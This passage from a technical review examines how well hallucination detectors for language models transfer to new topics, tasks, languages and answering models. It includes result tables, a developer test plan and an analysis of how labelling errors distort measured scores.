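Mixed definitions of hallucination could explain some of the conflict. Shelmanov and colleagues used one labeller and one definition throughout. In RAGTruth, people marked content that the supplied material didn't support, while for SQuAD a language model compared each answer with a reference. A detector that learned the first distinction wouldn't necessarily be good at the second, which may be why the probe failed to transfer even from one set of passage-based questions to another. The definitions in Vaddi and Vaddi differ even more. But *Beyond In-Domain Detection* labels every answer by whether it agrees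 with a reference, and ordinary trained detectors still transferred badly in that study.

Labelling whole answers may also explain why some detectors do poorly on new questions. With one label per answer, a detector can do well in training by recognising which questions are hard, which doesn't help on a new set of questions. When each claim has its own label, claims from the same biography share a subject, so the detector has to find some other difference between them. However, Simhi and colleagues also gave each answer a single label, and their probes transferred well between prompts, so whole-answer labels don't prevent transfer by themselves. None of these studies trained the same detector with both kinds of label, which would be needed to measure the effect of labelling.

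The best-supported explanation is that the prompts in the pessimistic studies were further from the training data. Shelmanov and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence, because they tested the same biography-trained head at two distances from its training data. On the seven topics, its PR-AUC was 0.10 to 0.22 higher than the best untrained method's. On the three question-answering sets, the difference was 0.045, 0.012 and −0.006. The pattern is the same for SAPLMA across studies. It beat most untrained methods when Mistral 7B wrote about artworks and landmarks, but did worse than perplexity when the test moved between trivia, reading and mathematics.

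People can't reliably predict how well a detector will transfer from how similar two sets of questions seem. TriviaQA and the city questions both ask for short facts, yet CLAP's score fell from 0.82 on TriviaQA to 0.57 on the city questions. Trivia questions range from easy to nearly impossible, while the city questions are all alike. Part of CLAP's score on TriviaQA may come from spotting the nearly impossible questions, which wouldn't help it determine whether a particular city is in a particular country.

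The detector's inputs probably matter too. Most of the near-chance results come from detectors that use hidden states or neuron activations, and the head that transferred best across topics used neither. But using attention doesn't guarantee good transfer, since ReDeEP, which relies partly on attention, scored 0.52 on SQuAD with settings chosen on RAGTruth. Obeso and colleagues did get good transfer from hidden states, with much more varied training data.

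The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. A claim-level detector trained on one subject can be useful on other subjects if the prompts ask for the same sort of answer. When the task changes, a detector trained on a single dataset is more likely than not to do worse than a good untrained one.

### A test plan

A developer can test transfer before release with a few hundred labelled answers.

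1. Collect prompts at each distance that users are likely to reach. For a detector trained on biographies, these might be histories of companies (new topic), one-line questions about people (new form), summaries of supplied documents (new task) and calculations (new kind of error).
2. Change only the prompts, and keep the answering model, the claim splitter, the labeller and the definition fixed.
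3. Run the best untrained detectors on the same claims, including one that compares several answers if the product could afford it.
4. Where there are enough labels, train a second detector on the new prompts. If it does well and the original doesn't, the original failed to transfer. If both do badly, more biographies or a better design won't help much.
5. Add negated claims, such as "Wren was not a professor of astronomy". Dubanowska and colleagues recommend this check and cite research in which negating the test sentences brought SAPLMA's accuracy down to chance.
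6. Include enough prompts of each kind to tell the trained and untrained detectors apart. With 100 prompts per topic, the head's PR-AUC in the test by Shelmanov and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.04. That is precise enough to confirm a lead of 0.15 but not one of 0.03.

Untrained detectors with adjustable settings need the same test, with the settings chosen on familiar prompts.

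### When to fall back on an untrained detector

For each kind of prompt in the test, the developer should use the trained detector only if the whole 95% interval for its lead over the best untrained detector is above zero. If the interval includes zero, the untrained detector is the safer choice because it doesn't depend on training data from any particular subject.

If a prompt differs from those in the test only in topic, the results on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B favour keeping a trained detector. If it differs in form, task or likely kind of error, an untrained detector should be the default until somebody has labelled a sample. A probe trained on long answers about many subjects, like the one by Obeso and colleagues, deserves more trust than one trained only on biographies, but it needs the same test.

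The product also has to identify which kind of prompt it has received. This can be easy for tasks known in advance, as it was for RAGTruth's JSON prompts. The sensitivity to the task that makes a detector less reliable can therefore help the product choose which detector to use.

Falling back on an untrained method doesn't guarantee useful warnings. On books and events, the best untrained method had an adjusted PR-AUC of 0.07 with Mistral 7B, which is barely better than guessing. Where neither detector does clearly better than guessing, the product should check claims against outside sources or tell readers that it hasn't checked them.

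## Testing on other languages and other models

Most labelled claims are in English and come from a few open models. A developer who wants to check Persian answers, or who switches to a newer model, can label new claims or reuse the old labels without knowing whether they will still help.

### From English biographies to three other languages

Shelmanov and colleagues trained detectors on English biographies by Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on biographies that the same model wrote in Russian, Chinese and German. The topic and the form of the prompt stayed the same, so this was mainly a test of language, though the Russian and Chinese prompts came from an earlier benchmark and so may name different people. All the scores below except the raw PR-AUC are adjusted for the base rate.

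| Language | Base rate | Uncertainty head, PR-AUC | Uncertainty head | Lookback Lens | SAPLMA | Best untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.3% | 0.457 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Russian | 33.7% | 0.581 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 22.6% | 0.556 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| German | 15.2% | 0.455 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The head's raw PR-AUC is higher in Russian than in English, but the difference disappears after adjusting for the share of false claims, which was about two and a half times as high in Gemma's Russian biographies. The head beat the best untrained method by between 0.13 and 0.18 in all four languages, so its English training was useful in each.

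Detectors that read hidden states did badly in Chinese. SAPLMA had a PR-AUC of 0.331 and Factoscope 0.350, while token entropy, which needs no training, scored 0.444. SAPLMA and Factoscope had both beaten every untrained method in Russian and German. The detectors that use attention weights, Lookback Lens and the uncertainty head, still outscored token entropy in Chinese. They also transferred best between topics, so attention weights look like the safer input when labels exist in only one language. However, the language test covered only one answering model.

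The study shows that English labels help in Russian, Chinese and German. It doesn't include a head trained on biographies in those languages, so it doesn't show how much labels in those languages would improve on English ones.

### Larger losses between English and Arabic

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) changed the language and the dataset separately and then together. It used TruthfulQA in English, the same questions in Arabic, and HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions whose topics include religion and Arab culture. Six models gave short answers, and GPT-4o labelled each answer as a whole. For each model, a small neural network learned to predict the labels from token probabilities and from how much the hidden states and attention weights changed between layers.

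The table gives ROC-AUCs averaged over the six models.

| Test set | Trained on the same set | Only language changed | Only dataset changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, English | 0.719 | 0.584 | – | 0.588 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.745 | 0.626 | 0.676 | – |
| HalluScore, Arabic | 0.681 | – | 0.699 | 0.650 |

Changing only the language cost 0.12 to 0.13. Changing only the dataset cost 0.07 in one direction and nothing in the other.

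The results behind these averages varied widely between models. For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained in English scored 0.780 in Arabic, about the same as one trained in Arabic (0.776). For SILMA-9B, an Arabic-focused model, the score fell from 0.789 to 0.433, which is worse than guessing. For Aya-23-8B, the score dropped by only 0.03 when a detector trained in English was tested on Arabic answers, but by 0.26 when one trained in Arabic was tested on English answers.

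Alansari and colleagues suggest that models trained on a balanced mix of languages represent English and Arabic more similarly, which makes transfer easier. In their plots, the features from the two languages overlapped more for Phi-4-mini and Aya than for the two Arabic-focused models. That fits the English-to-Arabic results, but it doesn't explain Aya's large loss in the other direction.

The HalluScore results are less reliable because the models got nearly everything wrong. Phi-4-mini's detector had the same F1 score in every run, 97.77, which is what it would get by flagging all 206 test answers if 197 were hallucinated. That would leave nine correct answers, so a ROC-AUC of 0.7 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way. Mu-SHROOM has the same problem when a detector scores whole answers. In the four languages that *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) tested, only three to seven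 answers per language contained no hallucination. Chinese had three, so each determined a third of the ROC-AUC. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), which tests English and Hindi probes on text that mixes the two languages, excludes transfer tests with fewer than five examples of either label, though even five is very few.

The method also needs a batch of Arabic answers in addition to a detector trained in English. Arabic token probabilities are systematically lower and more spread out than English ones, so without rescaling, a threshold chosen in English could flag too many Arabic claims. Alansari and colleagues therefore rescaled the features separately in each language, giving each feature the same bell-shaped distribution. This requires no Arabic labels, but a product couldn't do it for the first Arabic answer it received.

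Several differences could explain why Shelmanov and colleagues found so much less loss. They trained their head on about 84,000 labelled claims, while each detector in *CrossHallu* was trained on about 600 labelled answers. With whole-answer labels, a detector may also learn which questions are hard, and those can differ between languages. The detectors also used different inputs. Alansari and colleagues found that hidden-state features were the strongest overall, but when the language changed, attention and probability features often matched or beat them. *CrossHallu* doesn't compare its detectors with untrained methods, so it can't show whether training on English labels was better than using no labels.

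### Labels from the language itself

A detector trained in English can fail in Bengali even if false answers are no harder to detect in Bengali. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested whether detectors transfer between languages and whether false answers are harder to detect in some languages than in others. Four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered short factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and multiple-choice questions in all of these except Urdu.

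The models made many more mistakes in languages with less training data. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, for example, correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English and German but gave wrong answers in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. When detectors were trained and tested in the same language, their performance fell much less than the models' accuracy, often several times less. Detectors trained only in English did poorly in the other languages. Training them on pooled data from all the languages, including the test language, largely fixed this.

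The trained detectors use the model's activations at the first token of the answer. This may have made transfer between languages harder, because that token depends heavily on the script. However, averaging over up to ten tokens made little difference to performance. On these tasks, having labels in the target language seems to matter more than how well the model knows the language.

Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, provide the broadest evidence for pooling. They built PsiloQA, the collection of marked answers in 14 languages, and used it to train mmBERT, a multilingual text model with 307 million parameters. The detector reads a Wikipedia passage, a question and an answer, and marks the wrong parts of the answer. They trained one version on all 14 languages and 14 others on one language each.

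| Test set | PR-AUC, one language | PR-AUC, all languages | Languages that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA | 0.66 | 0.75 | 14 of 14 |
| Mu-SHROOM | 0.66 | 0.74 | 12 of 14 |

These figures are averages over the languages, calculated over characters rather than claims. English gained only 0.02 on each test set, probably because it already had almost 23,000 examples. German had about 1,500, and its score on Mu-SHROOM rose from 0.60 to 0.82. Finnish and Chinese got slightly worse on Mu-SHROOM.

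Rykov and colleagues call this cross-lingual transfer, but the pooled detector was trained on every language in the test. The results show that examples from other languages help when added to examples in the language being tested, but not that they can replace those examples. To test that, someone would have to leave one language out of the training data and test the detector on it.

The study comes closest to such a test with LettuceDetect, a detector built on a mainly English text model and trained on English answers from RAGTruth. On PsiloQA it did worse than plain token probability in 10 of the 14 languages. English was one of the ten, so the change of dataset accounts for some of the loss. But LettuceDetect trailed by 0.05 in English, 0.18 in Chinese and 0.24 in Hindi, which suggests that the change of language added to the loss.

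The languages a text model was pretrained on affect how well a detector built on it works, even when the detector's own training data covers every language tested. Rykov and colleagues also trained ModernBERT, which was pretrained mainly on English text, on the full PsiloQA set. It scored 0.82 in English and 0.54 in Persian, while mmBERT scored 0.85 and 0.75.

### Why entailment models cause trouble

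Dentan and colleagues found that untrained methods did better in English than in the other languages in MUCH, and they attribute this to entailment models being stronger in English. That explanation can apply only to CCP and SAR, since the other three methods they tested don't use an entailment model.

CCP depends on the entailment model to sort alternative words correctly. In the first case of the earlier example, "1650" had a CCP of 0.60 because two other years contradicted it and "London" was neutral. If a weaker entailment model wrongly labels the other years neutral, CCP rises to 1, which hides the language model's uncertainty about the date. If it wrongly labels "London" a contradiction, CCP falls to 0.30 and the claim looks more uncertain than it should. Both errors make the ranking of claims less accurate.

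The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In tests by Shelmanov and colleagues, CCP's lead over token entropy, adjusted for the base rate, was 0.12 in English, 0.10 in German and 0.08 in Russian, and it disappeared in Chinese. This is the pattern to expect if the entailment model works less well in languages further from English. On PsiloQA, however, CCP's lead over plain token probability was 0.03 in English, slightly larger in Arabic, Persian and Chinese, and almost zero in German, French and Spanish.

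In their version of semantic entropy, Datta and colleagues used LaBSE, a multilingual model that turns each answer into a vector, instead of an entailment model. They grouped answers whose vectors were similar enough. This suits single-name answers, but it might work less well for long sentences that differ only in a date, because their vectors could be very similar.

None of the untrained methods tested on PsiloQA marked exact spans well. Rykov and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each language, then measured the overlap between the marked text and the labelled errors. In English, three methods tied at 45.69% overlap, and there were similar ties in Czech, Finnish and Hindi. The methods probably tied because the best threshold found for each one marked the whole answer as wrong.

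### Poor labels can look like poor detection

A detector can score lower in another language just because the labels are less accurate. In audits by Shelmanov and colleagues, GPT-4o labelled 97% of English claims correctly but only 83% of German claims. Suppose a detector's true ROC-AUC is 0.85 in both languages, and each test set has 1,000 claims, 200 of them false.

- In English, the labeller misses 20 false claims and wrongly flags 10 correct ones, so 97% of its labels are right.
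- In German, it misses 80 false claims and wrongly flags 90 correct ones, so 83% are right.

If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, the measured ROC-AUC is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (A_{\text{true}} - 0.5)(q_1 - q_0)$$

where $q_1$ is the share of flagged claims that really are false and $q_0$ the share of accepted claims that are false. In English these are 180/190 and 20/810, which gives 0.82. In German they are 120/210 and 80/790, which gives 0.66. The detector is equally good in both languages, but it appears to lose 0.16 in German.

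The uncertainty head scored almost as high in German as in English, so it may be better in German than its score suggests. It's also possible that the head learned GPT-4o's labelling habits from the English training claims and that repeating them on the German claims raises its score.

Label errors can also distort comparisons between a model's accuracy and a detector's. Datta and colleagues marked an answer correct if it contained the exact string of the reference answer. This rule was right in over 95% of the English cases they checked and over 88% of those in other languages. It would count a correct name in an alternative Hindi spelling as a hallucination, which makes the model look less accurate and the detector look worse if it labels the answer correct. Part of the models' large drop in accuracy outside English may therefore come from the rule.

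The labels for PsiloQA have stronger support. Rykov and colleagues had people check only 100 English answers, but the detector trained on GPT-4o's labels also did well on the human-labelled Mu-SHROOM dataset in most of the 14 languages. That result would be unlikely in a language where most of the training labels were wrong.

### Translate the data or start again?

Translating existing labelled answers is the easiest way to get data in a new language. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate English test data into French, Bangla and Amharic, and a manual check found 96% of the translations accurate. But the answering model didn't write the translated text, so, as with planted errors, its hidden states may differ from those it has when it makes its own mistakes in the new language.

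Alansari et al. and Datta et al. translated the questions and had the models answer again. This produces natural errors, but the new answers need labels, and a bad translation can change the question. Some translation systems that Datta et al. tried turned the company name Future Shop into the Hindi for "shop of the future". With the system they chose, around 10% of the translations they checked still had errors, mostly spelling variations.

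Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026), in *Gaokerena*, adapted the uncertainty head to two Persian medical models. They first translated the original English training set and matched the claims to the text again, but found that this introduced shifts in meaning and ambiguous matches. They then built a new dataset entirely in Persian:

1. Both models answered the same 1,600 medical questions.
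2. Prompts in Persian extracted about 60,000 claims from one model's answers and 54,000 from the other's.
3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled each claim as supported, hallucinated or undecided, and training left out the undecided ones.
4. The program matched each claim to the answer's tokens, taking into account that one Persian word may take several tokens.

On 50 new answers from each model, the heads had PR-AUCs of 0.482 and 0.465 and ROC-AUCs of 0.785 and 0.781. The base rates were 21.0% and 17.5%. Adjusted for base rate, the PR-AUCs are 0.34 and 0.35, close to the 0.37 for Gemma's English biographies, although the models, subjects and labellers all differed.

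This result shows that the design can work in Persian with Persian labels. Ghassabi and colleagues didn't test a head trained in English or report a score for the translated version, so we can't tell how much the new labels helped. They also don't report having people check the labels. As they point out, claims in the same answer are related, so 50 answers per model are too few to detect small differences.

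### Changing the answering model

A white-box detector built for one model usually can't be used directly on another. Mistral 7B's uncertainty head takes values from 1,024 attention heads in a particular order, and other models have different numbers of heads that do different things. A developer can still reuse the labelled text by running the new model over the old model's answers (forced decoding), recording the new model's internal values, and training a new detector on those values with the old labels.

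Shelmanov and colleagues trained a detector for Gemma 2 9B on biographies written by Mistral 7B. It scored 0.435 on Gemma's biographies, compared with 0.461 for a detector trained on Gemma's text. They call the loss substantial and recommend a new training set for every model.

Obeso and colleagues drew a more optimistic conclusion from a similar test. They trained two probes for Mistral Small 24B, one on Mistral's own answers and one on answers by Llama 3.1 8B. The probes' ROC-AUCs differed by no more than 0.02. They released their labelled answers so that developers could reuse them for other models.

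They also tested whether a model can check another model's answers. Each of their five models read the others' answers, and a probe trained on the reading model's own answers scored them. This requires an extra run of the reading model, but not access to the activations of the model that wrote the answer.

| Test | What came from another model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shelmanov and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | training text | PR-AUC fell by 0.026 |
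| Obeso and colleagues, Mistral Small 24B | training text | ROC-AUC changed by at most 0.02 |
| Obeso and colleagues, five models | test answers | ROC-AUC typically changed by 0.02 to 0.04 |

The two teams disagree more in their wording than in their results. The loss of 0.026 is about one standard deviation of the head's PR-AUC on the same test set, so it could partly be chance. Even after the loss, the detector kept more than four fifths of its lead over CCP, which scored 0.307. The two teams' metrics aren't directly comparable, and Obeso and colleagues used entity-level labels, a wider range of prompts, and adapters that can adjust to the new model. But neither team found losses nearly as large as those other researchers reported when the task changed.

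Training a detector on another model's text can also give it more errors to learn from. About 26% of the claims in Mistral's training biographies were false, compared with 11% in Gemma's. Mistral's biographies contained about 18,000 false claims and Gemma's about 9,500, even though Gemma's contained more claims overall. Borrowing text could help developers of newer models that make few mistakes. The risk, again, is that the detector flags wording the new model wouldn't have used.

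Detectors that read only text can score any model's answers without retraining, but their performance still depends on their training data. Rykov and colleagues trained one version of mmBERT on English answers from PsiloQA, which come from many models, and another on question-answering data from RAGTruth. On HalluEntity's GPT-3.5 biographies, the PsiloQA version had a PR-AUC of 0.56 and the RAGTruth version 0.41. The difference can't be attributed to the variety of models alone, because PsiloQA also supplied over four times as many training examples.

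A detector needs a new threshold for each new answering model, even if it still ranks claims equally well. In MUCH, the share of answers with at least one false claim ranged from 48% to 77% between models, a wider range than the 53% to 69% between languages. Two detectors with the same ROC-AUC can also behave differently at their default thresholds. One of the two Persian heads caught 58% of false claims and 45% of its flags were correct, while the other caught 81% but only 30% of its flags were correct. Ghassabi and colleagues attribute this difference to when training happened to stop, and recommend tuning the threshold to how many claims people have time to review.

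A developer who changes models but keeps the same kind of prompt can reasonably start by reusing the old labels. A few hundred labelled claims from the new model are enough to set a threshold and catch a large failure, but not to measure a loss of 0.02. Reuse is harder to justify when a small open model checks a much stronger closed one. Obeso and colleagues found that every probe did worse on text from larger models, possibly because that text contains true facts that the smaller model has not learned.
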